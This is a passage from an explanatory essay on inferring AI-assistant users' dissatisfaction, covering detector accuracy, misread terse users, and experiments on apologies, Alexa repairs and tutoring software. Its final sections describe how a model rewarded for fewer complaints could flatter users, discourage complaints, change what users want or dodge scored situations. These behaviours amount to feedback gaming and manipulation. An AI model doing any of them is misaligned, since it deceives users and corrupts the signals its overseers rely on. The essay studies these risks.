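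Four participants ended up with something close to the engagement ranking. Two did so deliberately, because they thought like a company that wants to keep people on its site. The other two wanted an educational and trustworthy feed but couldn't tell which sources were reliable. Stating a value therefore isn't enough if the user also has to do the sorting, which an assistant could help with. The tenant may know that she wants a letter her landlord will take seriously but not whether it should be one paragraph or four.

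The study shows what people think a feed should contain, but not what they would enjoy for months. The researchers left out people whose behaviour already matched their stated wishes, and having participants design for somebody else probably encouraged high-minded choices. Participants also doubted that preferences stay fixed, and one said people might feel liberal on some days and different on others. So if an assistant stores the tenant's preference for plain letters, she needs an easy way to see and change it.

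### Asking without saying "you seem unhappy"

A question can reveal that the assistant has been inferring dissatisfaction the user hasn't voiced, which advocates of taking people at their word warn against. How much it reveals depends on the wording.

| Wording | What the tenant learns |
|---|---|
| "You seem unhappy with this letter. What's wrong?" | The assistant has judged her mood |
| "You've asked for two changes. Is anything else missing?" | It has kept track of requests she made openly |
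| "Would you like this shorter, or firmer?" | Nothing definite, though she may wonder why it asks |
| "Here's a shorter version as well." | Nothing, and she needn't reply |

A polite person will probably respond to the first wording by denying that she's unhappy. The other wordings let her get a better letter without discussing her feelings. They may still leave some discomfort, since Harari and Amir found no benefit from asking permission.

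Discreet wording also has a drawback, because it hides the inference from the user. Someone who objects to having their feelings inferred at all, as Véliz does, would find the last wording no better than the first. A setting that turns the inference off would help that person more than any wording.

The timing of the question can also reveal that the assistant has inferred dissatisfaction. If it asks only when its detector flags dissatisfaction, regular users will learn what the question means, however neutral the wording. Asking a few users at random as well would make the question less revealing. It would also help the company estimate how many unflagged users are dissatisfied.

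Asking can help after the tenant rewords a request, because it's still unclear what she wants. The assistant shouldn't ask after she says "thanks, that's fine".

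## How accurately dissatisfaction can be inferred

An assistant that asks about a problem only when it suspects one must often be right, and accuracy matters even more if it adapts without asking. Software can identify messages from dissatisfied users better than chance, but it's wrong too often to be trusted about any single message. It also makes more mistakes with some people than with others.

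### How a detector is built and scored

To build a detector, a developer usually trains a model on messages labelled as dissatisfied or not. The model then scores other labelled messages, and the detector flags those that score above a threshold the developer has picked. Some detectors don't need this training; *TRACE*, for example, lists the signals in a prompt and has a language model judge each conversation. But the developer still needs labelled examples to measure how well they work.

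Two numbers describe its performance at a given threshold:

precision = dissatisfied messages flagged / all messages flagged

recall = dissatisfied messages flagged / all dissatisfied messages

Lowering the detector's threshold catches more dissatisfied messages, which raises recall, but it usually produces more false alarms, which lowers precision. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) summarizes this trade-off as roughly the detector's average precision as the threshold moves from strictest to most lenient.

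These scores are meaningful only relative to the base rate, the share of all messages that come from dissatisfied users. A detector that scored messages at random would have an AUPRC about equal to the base rate, so an AUPRC of 33% is no better than chance if a third of messages come from dissatisfied users, but far better than chance if one in twenty does. Accuracy is even easier to misread, because a detector that never flags anything is right 82% of the time if 18% of messages come from dissatisfied users.

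### Whose label counts

All of these numbers measure agreement with the labels, so they depend on who did the labelling. Users are the best source of labels because dissatisfaction is their own reaction. Observers are cheaper and easier to find, and many studies use them instead.

Observers often misjudge how satisfied a user is. In *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search* (2022), 51 people put questions to a search assistant that was really a person, and graded each dialogue from 0 to 4. Groups of three outsiders then graded dialogues as they thought the user would. The outsiders' median grade matched the user's in only 33% of dialogues, or 62% if the top two grades count as one. After discussing their disagreements, the outsiders agreed with one another almost perfectly but still matched the user at most 66% of the time, so agreement among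 observers is weak evidence that they have judged the user correctly.

The outsiders also tended to err by overestimating satisfaction. In 29 of the 33 dialogues where they and the user were at least two grades apart, the user was less satisfied. The most common reason users gave was that the reply was too short, and the second most common was that it was too long. The tenant may likewise have disliked the length of her four paragraphs, which an outsider could easily think fine.

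*A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025) found a similar gap in Dutch customer-service chats. 179 participants played customers and then labelled the emotions in their own messages, which observers also labelled. Agreement between participants and observers averaged about 0.21, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Both marked annoyance in only 15% of the messages where either did. Observers also saw a lot of gratitude that participants hadn't reported, probably because the observers relied on phrases such as "thank you". The participants were playing a part and had no training in labelling, which may explain some of the disagreement.

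### What ChatGPT users' own labels show

Saito and colleagues tested dissatisfaction detectors against users' own labels. They used English conversations collected by Kim and colleagues, in which participants had marked the ChatGPT replies that disappointed them. They labeled a message as dissatisfied if it came straight after one of those replies. Of the 824 messages in 107 dialogues, 147 (17.8%) were labeled dissatisfied.

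They tried 12 methods with four kinds of input. The table shows the AUPRC for three of the methods, where chance is 17.8%.

| Method | ChatGPT's reply only | User's message only | Reply and message | User's previous and current messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-small, a small language model trained on the labels | 32.0 | 33.1 | 33.0 | 33.2 |
| GPT-5.1, given instructions but no examples | 20.3 | 25.9 | 19.9 | 23.7 |
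| Local outlier factor, which looks for unusual messages | 26.2 | 20.0 | 27.5 | 32.8 |

The best scores are nearly twice what chance would give, so users' messages contain some evidence of dissatisfaction. But an average precision of about one in three means many false alarms. GPT-5.1 did worse than a far smaller model, and giving it two examples raised its best score only to 26.1. It was told to answer yes or no, which may have lowered its score because the measure favors finer distinctions. Newer models might also do better.

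BERT-small inferred dissatisfaction almost as well from ChatGPT's reply alone as from the user's reaction to it. Much of what it learned may therefore be which replies tend to disappoint people, and a company could learn that without studying anyone's behaviour. The method that looks for unusual messages relied much more on what the user wrote. Its score rose by almost 13 points when it could compare a message with the user's previous one, and three similar methods using the same text representation gained 4 to 10 points. The trained classifiers and GPT-5.1 gained almost nothing from the previous message.

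Comparing a user's messages seems to help by revealing a change of style. One user asked how to uninstall a program, got general advice, and replied, "Isnt there other way to delete it". But dissatisfied users don't always change their style. Another user asked for "10 more" unusual uses for a brick and then, dissatisfied with the list, for "5 more". The method gave the "5 more" message a low score because it was so similar to the previous one. This kind of detector can miss users who repeat themselves, even though repetition is one of the best-known signs of dissatisfaction.

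Context can also create false alarms. After ChatGPT had explained how to program a search function, one user typed only "displaySearchResults(results)". GPT-5.1 flagged the message when it could also see ChatGPT's reply, apparently because the message didn't fit the reply. The user had simply moved on to another part of the program. A detector could make the same mistake if the tenant followed her letter with a question about boiler pressure.

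The sample is small, and two features of the study probably make the detectors look better than they are. Messages from one conversation could appear in both the training and the test data, so a model may have benefited from having seen part of the same conversation. Saito and colleagues also had to exclude 50 of the 157 dialogues, almost a third, because they ended immediately after a disappointing reply and left no further user message for a detector to read.

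### Feedback in chat logs

Studies of ordinary chat logs are larger but mostly lack users' own labels. Liu and colleagues labelled every message after the first in just over 100 conversations from WildChat and LMSYS, a collection from a site where people compare models. They found feedback in 43 of 74 second messages in LMSYS and 30 of 34 in WildChat. From the fifth message on, nearly every message contained some. Most of it was negative, and some of the rare praise was for complying with requests that the model should have refused.

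Much of this negative feedback is probably not dissatisfaction, because the researchers count requests for additions, which people also make when they are happy with their progress. If it were all dissatisfaction, hardly anyone would be content by the fifth message. In the conversations that Saito and colleagues used, users judged the replies themselves, and fewer than one message in five followed a reply they found disappointing.

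Liu and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, look for the feedback automatically. On excerpts chosen because they contained feedback, its precision was 100%, but it had almost no chance of raising a false alarm there. On whole conversations, precision fell to 61.1% and recall to 35.9%. The researchers counted feedback in about two-thirds of second messages and in a larger share of later ones. Although the published totals don't quite add up, messages flagged at random would have contained feedback about as often as those the model flagged.

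Nam and colleagues studied something narrower, the sentiment of developers' messages to a coding assistant at Google. Over nine weeks, their software rated about 7% of roughly 36,000 turns as negative and 1% as positive. Developers clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on only 0.6% of turns, so the software detected positive or negative sentiment more than 13 times as often as developers gave a rating.

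The signal matched observers' judgments fairly well. Two of the researchers labelled a sample by hand, and the software agreed with them in 75% of cases overall and 85% for negative messages. To reach that level, the software needed a second model to separate developers' own words from pasted error messages, which it had mistaken for anger. Only 32 turns could be checked against the developers' own ratings. The signal tended to agree with those ratings, but the study doesn't report how many unhappy developers the software missed.

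Nam and colleagues also found that developers who wrote more negatively in the first four weeks were less likely to return to the assistant in the next four, but the correlation was only 0.15, which accounts for about 2% of the variation. Work requirements and habit probably matter more.

A signal such as conversation length can indicate dissatisfaction in one product and satisfaction in another. At Google, conversations with negative sentiment lasted about 10 turns, compared with 4 for neutral ones. In the conversational search study, dissatisfied users had shorter dialogues than satisfied ones. This may be because a developer with a broken program has to keep going, while someone with a casual question can give up.

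### What a thousand flags are worth

Suppose a company runs a detector on 1,000 messages like the tenant's reworded request. In the first column below, 178 of them come from dissatisfied users, as in the data from Saito and colleagues, and the detector has a precision of 61% and a recall of 36%. GPT-4o-mini had about the same precision and recall, but matching them here would be a much better result because dissatisfaction is less common. The second column shows the same detector after the assistant has improved and only 50 messages come from dissatisfied users.

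| | 178 dissatisfied | 50 dissatisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Dissatisfied and flagged | 64 | 18 |
| Content but flagged | 41 | 47 |
| Dissatisfied but missed | 114 | 32 |
| Content and left alone | 781 | 903 |
| Precision | 61% | 28% |

The detector catches 36% of the dissatisfied messages and flags 5% of the others in both columns. But the second column has far more contented users, so a larger share of the flags are wrong. A detector that a company tested on a poor assistant will therefore be less trustworthy on a good one.

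In both columns, a flag is weak evidence for adapting to one person. In the first, a flag on the tenant's message means a 61% chance that she is dissatisfied. If the length, the tone and the missing date are equally likely causes, the chance that she wants a shorter letter is about 20%, which is barely enough to justify asking her under the earlier threshold rule. In the second column, that chance is about 9%, so the assistant should not act on the flag.

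The same flags are much more useful for measuring a trend, because the company can correct for mistakes it knows the detector makes:

share dissatisfied = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate)

The false-alarm rate is the share of contented messages that the detector flags, which is 5% here. In the first column it flags 105 messages, so the estimate is (0.105 − 0.05) / (0.36 − 0.05), or about 18%. In the second it flags 65, so the estimate is about 5%. Both estimates are correct, even though the detector missed most of the dissatisfied messages each time. Without the correction, the company would see flags fall by 38% and underestimate the improvement, since dissatisfaction fell by 72%.

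The correction works only while the detector's error rates stay the same. If users began to write shorter messages, perhaps because they were typing on phones, recall could drop, and the company might mistake the fall in detected dissatisfaction for an improvement. The company would also need users' own labels to estimate the error rates. And it can't compare two groups fairly if the detector is more accurate for one than for the other.

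### Who is misread

The clearest evidence that mistakes are more common for some people than for others concerns people who say little. *Does the Voice Matter?* (Michael, Ellis and colleagues, 2026) studied calls that an automated voice agent made to eye patients. About 59% of what patients said came in turns of one or two words. Three listeners labelled 150 turns from six calls, half of them frustrated, and the researchers had language models judge the transcripts. The table shows how often the two strongest models both called a frustrated turn calm every time they judged it.

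| Length of turn | Frustrated turns | Confidently judged calm |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 words | 26 | 19 (73%) |
| 3–10 words | 25 | 10 (40%) |
| 11 words or more | 24 | 4 (17%) |

In a larger set of 30 calls, each of five models caught only 3 or 4 of the 39 frustrated one-word turns. The words alone often don't show whether someone is frustrated. Two patients answered "Some of the time" to similar questions, and the listeners heard frustration in one but not the other. The labels come from observers rather than the speakers themselves, and the researchers picked calls that were likely to contain frustration. Still, the pattern by length is very strong, which suggests that models would struggle to detect dissatisfaction in the tenant's three-word reply, "ok thank you".

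If the detector misclassifies a message because its writer is terse, it will probably misclassify her next hundred messages in the same way. So these mistakes don't average out over time, and the company will count her as satisfied.

People who write in languages other than English may also be misread. Saito and colleagues repeated their tests on small sets of Polish, Spanish and Japanese conversations. Comparing a message with the previous one, which had helped a lot in English, gave no consistent benefit. Using only the user's message scored 16–17% in Polish, against a chance level of 13%. One Japanese user told ChatGPT that it had the wrong television programme but hadn't marked its reply as disappointing, so in that case even an obvious correction didn't signal dissatisfaction. The Spanish set had only six dialogues, and none of the three sets was big enough to train on, so the differences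 may come from the method as much as from language or culture.

Saito and colleagues don't report separate results for people writing in a second language or for neurodivergent people, but the way detectors work suggests they could misjudge both groups. Someone who struggles with English may write briefly, then paste in a polished paragraph from a translation program, and a method that looks for changes of style could flag the difference as a sign of dissatisfaction. A person who is habitually blunt, as some autistic people are, might set off a sentiment detector without being annoyed. These are guesses, and a company would have to test for such mistakes with people from these groups.

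Age affects behaviour that search engines have long used to measure satisfaction. *Auditing Search Engines for Differential Satisfaction Across Demographics* (Mehrotra, Sharma and colleagues, 2017) examined two weeks of data from 4 million Bing users. Older users looked more satisfied on all four measures, including how rarely they reworded a search. But they also more often just wanted to reach a particular website, which is an easy search to satisfy. If they read more slowly as well, a rule that counts 30 seconds on a page as success would overstate their satisfaction. Once the researchers allowed for such differences, most of the gap disappeared, though older users still seemed slightly more satisfied. A company that relied on the raw figures would have overstated how badly it was serving younger users.

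A detector can also fail people because their tastes are unusual. *Minority-Aware Satisfaction Estimation in Dialogue Systems via Preference-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Pang and Kawahara, 2025) used emotional-support conversations in which people rated the help as they went along. It defined the minority as people who gave high ratings no more than 60% of the time, so the term refers to people who were hard to please, not to an ethnic or social group. This minority made up 18.6% of conversations and responded noticeably better to emotional support than to advice and information, while the majority liked both about equally. A single model trained on everyone learns mainly from the majority. Modelling the groups separately improved the estimates, particularly for the minority, who are the people a dissatisfaction detector most needs to get right.

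### What voice and longer histories might add

In the clinical calls, audio helped only some models detect frustration in short replies, even though a voice carries information that a transcript loses. When Michael and colleagues told Gemini 2.5 Pro to pay attention to how patients spoke, it caught 23 of the 39 frustrated one-word turns. It also flagged 77 of the 278 that weren't frustrated, so fewer than a quarter of its flags were correct. When the instruction didn't mention delivery, it caught only 4. A newer model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, caught 4 even when told to listen for delivery, and did slightly worse overall with audio than with text. A company can't assume that an upgrade will preserve this ability.

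*Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It* (Luo, Lu and Salam, 2026) tested eight models that take speech directly. The researchers used a speech synthesizer to produce the same question in a neutral and a mildly frustrated voice. When the wording was neutral, no model labelled the frustrated voice as frustrated in more than 3.1% of clips, although seven of the eight usually recognized strong acted anger. People who heard excerpts were right 65.3% of the time. In the two models whose internals the researchers could examine, the difference between the voices was detectable early in processing but had mostly faded by the time the model answered. Better training might therefore recover it.

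Even the human listeners weren't very reliable, and they labelled a quarter of the neutral clips frustrated. The clips were also synthesized, and "frustrated" meant only that the synthesizer had been set to sound that way, so the listeners weren't judging anyone's actual feelings. A camera would add facial expressions, but developers would still need users' reports to learn what those expressions meant.

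More context from the same conversation helps only a little. When Michael and colleagues gave the models up to six of a patient's earlier turns, accuracy from the transcript rose by only about two points. Background about the person may not be enough either. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026), four AI judges predicted which parts of a personalized research report its user had liked. The judges had the same material as the user, including research papers that mattered to that person, but did no better than always guessing "liked".

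A long history of someone's reactions could be more useful than either, because it would show what is normal for that person. Saito and colleagues found a gain from a single earlier message, which suggests that a longer history would help, at least in English. If the tenant had ended her last twenty conversations with "ok thank you", including those where she later said the letter had worked, the assistant would have little reason to take it as a sign of dissatisfaction this time.

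## Whether acting on it leaves users better off

Correctly inferring that users are dissatisfied helps them only if the system responds usefully. Researchers have tested this since the 1990s with ride-hailing apps, voice assistants, games and tutoring software, usually by responding to a problem that nobody had complained about. Some responses helped, many made little difference, and a few did harm. The studies differ in what they count as helping, and several measured only whether people came back.

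### Apologizing for late rides

The largest experiment took place at Uber in 2017. Uber's app shows riders how long a trip should take, and riders whose trips ran very late later spent 5–10% less than similar riders who arrived on time. *Toward an Understanding of the Economics of Apologies* (Halperin, Ho and colleagues, 2019) tested whether an apology could win back some of that spending.

The experiment involved 1.5 million riders in six of Uber's largest markets. A trip counted as late if its delay was among the worst 5% expected in that city, which usually meant 10 to 15 minutes. An hour after a late trip, Uber emailed the rider an apology, a $5 coupon or both, while a comparison group got nothing. The apology had three versions, and assignment was random. The researchers then tracked each rider's spending for 84 days, subtracting the value of any coupons used. The table compares the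 spending of riders who were emailed with that of riders who were not.

| Apology | No coupon, 7 days | No coupon, 84 days | Coupon, 7 days | Coupon, 84 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | +1.5% | +0.8% |
| Basic apology | +0.7% | −0.9% | +1.5% | +0.9% |
| Admission that the estimate was wrong | +0.6% | −0.6% | +1.3% | +1.1% |
| Promise to do better | −0.2% | −1.4% | +0.8% | −0.6% |

A coupon alone raised first-week spending by about 1.5%, or some 70 cents, after subtracting the coupon's value. An apology alone had no clear effect in the first week, and over 84 days riders who got only an apology spent slightly less than those who got nothing. Promising to do better seems to have been the worst approach, since over the 84 days it cancelled out even the coupon's benefit.

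Some riders had more late trips, and Uber apologized again to a random half of them. A second apology with a coupon made no significant difference. A third one reduced spending, compared with riders who also had three late trips but got only two apologies. Halperin and colleagues think an apology implies a promise. It suggests that the delay was a one-off, so the rider expects better and is more disappointed by the next one. An assistant that told the tenant "Sorry, I'll keep it short" and then wrote another four paragraphs would break a promise in the same way.

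The evidence against apologies is weaker than it looks in the table. Riders opened only about 30% of the emails, so an apology may have had more effect on those who read it. Coupons also had no advantage over apologies in the raw averages. First-week spending was $45.42 with no email, $45.74 with just a coupon and $45.75 with just an apology. Spending was higher with the coupon only after the researchers adjusted for small differences between the groups, which arose because Uber's software couldn't balance people who joined during the experiment. The number of trips is better evidence, because it was higher with the coupon even without adjustment, at 2.88 against 2.85. Three of the four researchers worked for Uber at the time, though their contract gave nobody the right to review the paper beforehand.

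Via, a company that sells shared rides, tried a wider range of responses in New York that summer. *Frustration-Based Promotions* (Cohen, Fiszer and Kim, 2021) covers 3,982 riders who had waited over 10 minutes longer than promised, or whose trip took more than twice as long as Google predicted for a private car. Via contacted them without waiting for a complaint. Riders who received a $5 credit spent 12% more over the next four weeks than riders who received nothing. Neither an apology by text message nor a refund of the fare made a significant difference.

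The credit worked after long waits but not after slow trips, perhaps because passengers could see the traffic and didn't blame Via. Within 18 days, riders with the credit had spent an average of $5 more than riders without it, which Cohen and colleagues consider a quick return. After the researchers subtracted the $5, though, the difference in spending wasn't statistically clear until the eighth week.

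Via ran two more experiments that autumn. In Washington, a half-price ride, worth about $1.80, worked roughly as well as a $5 credit. In New York, a $5 credit on the anniversary of joining Via had no significant effect on spending. Uber's coupons did better after a late trip than at random times. The New York and Uber results suggest that the credit repaired some of the damage from a bad experience and wasn't simply a discount. But Via's anniversary experiment was small and involved different riders, and people could use Uber's random coupons several times in a week, which would itself have lowered their net spending.

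Via's first experiment also had a technical fault. The software put nobody in the comparison group for the first week, and for four weeks it gave credits to some riders who should have had refunds. Cohen and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only the later data. The estimated increase in spending was 27 cents a day for the credit, 20 for the apology and 17 for the refund. Only the credit's effect was statistically significant, but the three estimates are too close to show that the credit worked better than the apology.

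The refund also shows a problem with measuring success by spending. By Via's measure, the $5 credit succeeded and the refund failed, even though the refund was worth more to the rider because it averaged $5.62 and she could spend it on anything, not just Via rides.

### Repairing misunderstood requests

Voice assistants can go further than compensation and fix the fault for the next person who encounters it. *Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI Agents* (Ponnusamy, Ghias and colleagues, 2019) describes how Amazon's Alexa learned to do this from people who reworded their requests. If someone says "play maj and dragons", gets an error and then says "play imagine dragons", the second request shows how to repair the first.

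The system used three months of anonymized logs from millions of customers and treated requests no more than 45 seconds apart as one session. A session counted as a failure if the customer cut Alexa off, for example by saying "stop", or gave up after an error. Otherwise, it counted as a success. The system would replace request *s* with request *t* if:

*n* × P(success after *t*) > P(success after *s*)

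Here *n* is the average number of times that people who start with *s* go on to say *t*. Suppose that 40 of every 100 people who say "play maj and dragons" then say "play imagine dragons" once, and that the new wording ends well 90% of the time. The left side is 0.4 × 0.9, or 0.36. If the original wording ends well only 5% of the time, Alexa replaces it, and the next customer gets the right band at once. Alexa doesn't ask first, because the researchers thought confirming every replacement would also annoy people.

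Amazon compared Alexa with and without these replacements for over two weeks, and the replacements reduced failures by more than 30%. Three months after the launch, about 12 replacements did significantly better than the original wording for every one that did significantly worse. A model detected these failures from what customers said and how Alexa replied, so someone who got the wrong song and let it play might have counted as satisfied. But human reviewers checked 5,679 replacements and found 93.4% accurate, so it is unlikely that the model's errors explain the whole improvement.

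Pooling many people's behaviour seems to have been essential. Ponnusamy and colleagues also trained a neural network on individual pairs of failed and reworded requests, and only 55.2% of its replacements were accurate. The two methods differed in other ways, but the gap fits the idea that one person's rewording is weak evidence unless many others make the same one.

Some replacements were still wrong. Alexa changed "play carter five by lil wayne" to "play carter four by lil wayne", which is a different album. The researchers suggest that such mistakes can happen when people can't get what they want for a while and ask for something similar, which the system then treats as a correction. Amazon removed replacements that performed worse than the original wording, but that check depends on customers reacting visibly to the wrong album.

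*Self-Aware Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI* (2022), later work at Amazon, reports that repeating this process leads to needless repairs and missed ones over time if training ignores Alexa's earlier replacements. Once Alexa replaces a request, customers react to the replacement rather than to their own words, and the next round of training learns from those reactions. A version that accounted for its own replacements reduced failures by up to 31%.

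Samsung also used signs of dissatisfaction to repair its phone assistant. *Exploring User Dissatisfaction* (Mahato, Kumar and colleagues) describes a system that flags unsatisfactory conversations and looks for a cause, such as a misheard word or a request sent to the wrong app. In one example, a user asked for a work alarm and the assistant tried to create a calendar event. A language model then wrote similar requests, and developers used them to train the assistant. The assistant completed 83.1% of tasks in June 2022 and 92.6% in March 2024.

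This before-and-after figure is weak evidence because there was no comparison group. Samsung may have improved the assistant in other ways during those 21 months, and its users may have changed what they asked for. Suppose the assistant always completes 95% of easy requests and 60% of hard ones. If users gave up on many of the hard ones, and easy requests rose from 66% to 93% of the total, the completion rate would rise from 83.1% to about 92.6% without any improvement in the assistant. A shift that large is unlikely, but a smaller one could explain part of the rise.

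Samsung's other figures add to the doubt. The share of conversations that its system flagged as unsatisfactory rose from 26% in the first half of 2023 to 31% in early 2024. The detector may have become more sensitive, or users more demanding, but these figures don't show that dissatisfaction fell. About four-fifths of the failures for which the software found a cause were network and server faults, which training an assistant on more requests won't fix. Amazon's result is more convincing because the company ran both versions of Alexa during the same weeks.

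### Responding to the feeling

*This Computer Responds to User Frustration* (Klein, Moon and Picard, 1999) tested whether software can help by addressing the user's frustration itself. Seventy people played a web game for five minutes, and for half of them the game froze at times while the clock kept running. The computer then gave each person one of three questionnaires. The first left no room to mention problems or feelings, and the second invited people to describe both. The third asked how frustrated they were, then showed messages expressing sympathy and apologizing for the computer's part in the experience.

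Everyone then played a deliberately dull version that didn't freeze, and they could quit after three minutes. Those who had received sympathy played significantly longer than the other two groups, and those who had been allowed to vent played no longer than those whose feelings had been ignored.

Klein and colleagues conclude that sympathy relieved frustration. But sympathy also lengthened play among people whose first game had never frozen, so the longer play may have had another cause, such as a sense of obligation to a sympathetic computer. Playing a dull game for longer is also a doubtful benefit. And because the computer asked people how they felt instead of inferring it, the experiment is better evidence about asking than about acting on an inference.

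Tutoring software offers a better test, because researchers can measure what students learn. *I Feel Your Pain*, a review by D'Mello, Blanchard and colleagues, includes an experiment with Affective AutoTutor, which teaches subjects such as physics and computer literacy through conversation. The tutor estimated whether students were bored, confused or frustrated from their messages, posture and faces, and responded with encouragement. For example, it might tell a confused student that the material was confusing but they would get it if they kept going.

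In the experiment, 84 students had two half-hour sessions with either the encouraging tutor or the ordinary version. Students who knew little about the subject learned more with the encouraging tutor, but only in the second session. Students who already knew a lot learned less with it in the first session. People often say this research shows that encouragement helps weaker students and not stronger ones, which fits these results but omits the delay.

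Experiments with other tutors had mixed results:

| Tutor | What it responded to | What it did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GazeTutor (48 students) | Eyes wandering from the lesson | Told students to pay attention and repeated what they had missed | Better answers to questions that needed deep reasoning |
| UNC-ITSPOKE (72 students) | Correct answers given with apparent uncertainty | Explained the point further | Slightly more learning, but not significantly |
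| Learning companion (61 children) | Face, posture, skin response and pressure on the mouse | Mirrored the child's reactions and gave encouragement | No overall effect on frustration or perseverance |
| Aplusix agent (80 students) | Time and number of steps taken on a problem | Sent motivational messages | No gain in learning, though students preferred it |

GazeTutor's results reversed AutoTutor's pattern. The most able students gained the most, and the least able learned somewhat less than they did without it. Responding to students' states therefore doesn't always help the weaker ones. D'Mello and colleagues observe that the effects of such tutors almost always vary with the student or the task. Some of that variation could be chance, since the experiments are small and the researchers split the students into even smaller groups.

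The UNC-ITSPOKE experiment gave one group of students the extra explanations at random moments, which made it possible to separate the benefit of good timing from the benefit of more teaching. The results were disappointing, but the tutor often failed to detect uncertainty and so had fewer chances to help. The explanations might have worked with a better detector.

Any experiment of this kind tests the detector and the response together. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a change helps a user by 3 units if she wants it and harms her by 2 if she doesn't. If 61% of flagged users want the change, making it for all of them helps them by an average of 1.05 units. If only 28% want it, the change harms them by an average of 0.6. If a company improved its assistant, fewer users would be dissatisfied and a larger share of the detector's flags would be false alarms, so the company would have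 to test the same response again.

Relieving an unpleasant feeling can also remove its benefits. In two experiments with 63 and 76 students, two characters in an educational game contradicted each other about flawed research. Students did substantially better on later tests only where the contradictions confused them, probably because they had to think harder to resolve them. A tutor that rushed to clear up every sign of confusion would have deprived them of that benefit. Similarly, a user who wants to learn to write a formal letter may get more from struggling with a draft than from receiving an easier one.

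### Fixing the cause or commenting on the feeling

These studies give some support to fixing the cause of dissatisfaction rather than commenting on the feeling. Alexa's replacements, which didn't mention how customers felt, have the best evidence of any response described here. Uber's apologies on their own achieved little and may have done harm. But AutoTutor's encouragement helped some students, while UNC-ITSPOKE's extra explanations had no clear effect.

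The experiments with late rides can't settle the question because a late trip can't be undone, so the coupons, credits and refunds could only compensate riders. The closest thing to a direct comparison is the experiment with the children's learning companion, which gave some children encouragement and others messages about the task. It found no significant overall difference, but with only 61 children it could easily have missed one.

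The system also has to know the cause before it can fix it. D'Mello and colleagues note that a student may be bored because the work is too easy, too hard or seemingly pointless. Stressing how useful mathematics is might motivate a student who sees no point in it. But when researchers tried this with students who were weak at mathematics, the students valued the subject less because they found the message threatening. A tutor can therefore make things worse even when it detects boredom correctly.

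Uber and Via had an advantage because they knew the car was late without interpreting anyone's behaviour. Alexa could find the cause because many customers made the same request and reworded it in the same way. Far fewer people ask for a letter about a boiler that has been off since Tuesday, so an assistant has less to learn from when the tenant rewords her request.

The outcomes measured matter as much as the responses. Learning is the closest of them to something people wanted from the software. People can keep spending and playing without being glad they did. Their stated preferences aren't a sufficient measure either. Students preferred the Aplusix agent but learned no more from it, and in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, clarifying questions made people feel better understood but also made them more likely to accept faulty replies.

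For the tenant, a good outcome would be a reply from her landlord with a date for the repair. Her assistant will seldom see that reply, and it can't infer one from her next visit or a cheerful "thank you". To learn whether shorter letters help people like her, a company could give them to a random half of the users it flagged, then ask all the flagged users a week later whether the letter had worked.

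## Whether optimizing on dissatisfaction leads to manipulation

A company seldom learns whether a letter its assistant drafted had the intended effect, but it constantly sees signs of users' dissatisfaction and could reward its model for reducing them. The model could do that by helping people better or by talking them out of complaining. In products already in use, training on users' reactions has produced evasive tricks and contributed to flattery. The evidence that such training teaches models to manipulate vulnerable people comes mainly from simulations.

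### What counts as manipulation

Researchers don't agree on a definition of manipulation. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes four features that definitions draw on. Suppose the tenant's assistant has learned to tell people that firm letters annoy landlords, because users who believe this ask for fewer changes.

| Feature | Meaning | In the example |
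|---|---|---|
| Incentive | The behaviour earns a higher reward in training | Fewer requests for changes count as success |
| Intent | The behaviour is systematic and makes sense as a plan | The assistant says this mainly to people who are about to ask for changes |
| Covertness | The person doesn't know how the system is trying to influence her | She takes it for ordinary advice about landlords |
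| Harm | The person ends up worse off than she would have been | She sends a weaker letter and waits longer for heating |

Carroll and colleagues distinguish manipulation from persuasion and coercion by whether the influence is covert. If a person knows about the influence, it is persuasion when she accepts it and coercion when she doesn't. Manipulation doesn't require lying, since someone who wants to keep a friend from flying can mention real crashes.

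Intent is hard to establish in a model, even though Carroll and colleagues don't claim that the model has a mind. Harm is also hard to establish, because people disagree about which changes in someone's beliefs are bad. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines manipulation more simply, as an AI system covertly steering a user towards an objective hidden from her. Avoiding complaints could be such an objective, even if nobody at the company meant to hide it.

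Feedback gaming is a broader term for anything a model does to earn better feedback without serving the user better, including tricks too crude to influence anyone.

### Five ways to lower the signal

A model that earns rewards for reducing signs of dissatisfaction can do so in at least five ways.

| What the model learns to do | With the tenant | Is it manipulation? |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the cause | It puts the date of the breakdown in the first draft | No |
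| Flatter | It praises her instructions and calls the letter excellent | It can be, if the praise hides a fault |
| Discourage complaint | It warns that more changes would weaken the letter | Yes, if the warning is a pretext |
| Change what she wants | It convinces her that asking for a repair date is unreasonable | Yes, if she doesn't see why it does this |
| Avoid situations that are scored | It asks another question instead of writing a draft | Usually not, but it is feedback gaming |

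The company can't easily tell these apart, because what it records is a product of three quantities:

recorded dissatisfaction = *d* × *s* × *r*

Here *d* is the share of replies that leave users dissatisfied, *s* is the share of those users who show it, and *r* is the share of those cases that the company scores. If *d* is 20%, *s* is 50% and *r* is 100%, the company records dissatisfaction after 10% of replies. Cutting any one of the three by a tenth lowers that to 9%. An assistant can lower *s* by discouraging complaints, or *r* by avoiding situations that the company scores. Even a fall in *d* doesn't prove that service has improved, since flattery and lower expectations can make people content with equally poor replies.

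### What Cursor's model learned

Cursor makes a code editor with an AI agent called Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) is the company's account of training Composer on users' reactions. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model tries things and training makes the better-rewarded behaviour more likely.

Cursor releases a version of Composer, collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from users' interactions with it, and converts their responses into rewards. It then adjusts the model, runs a set of tests and releases the new version. The cycle takes about five hours, so users may get several new versions in a day. Jackson and colleagues prefer real users to simulated ones because a programmer is much harder to simulate than a computer.

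In a test with live users, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. Replies also came 10.3% faster, which could explain some of the drop in dissatisfied follow-ups. These gains are modest, but they are better evidence than a benchmark score because they come from people doing their own work.

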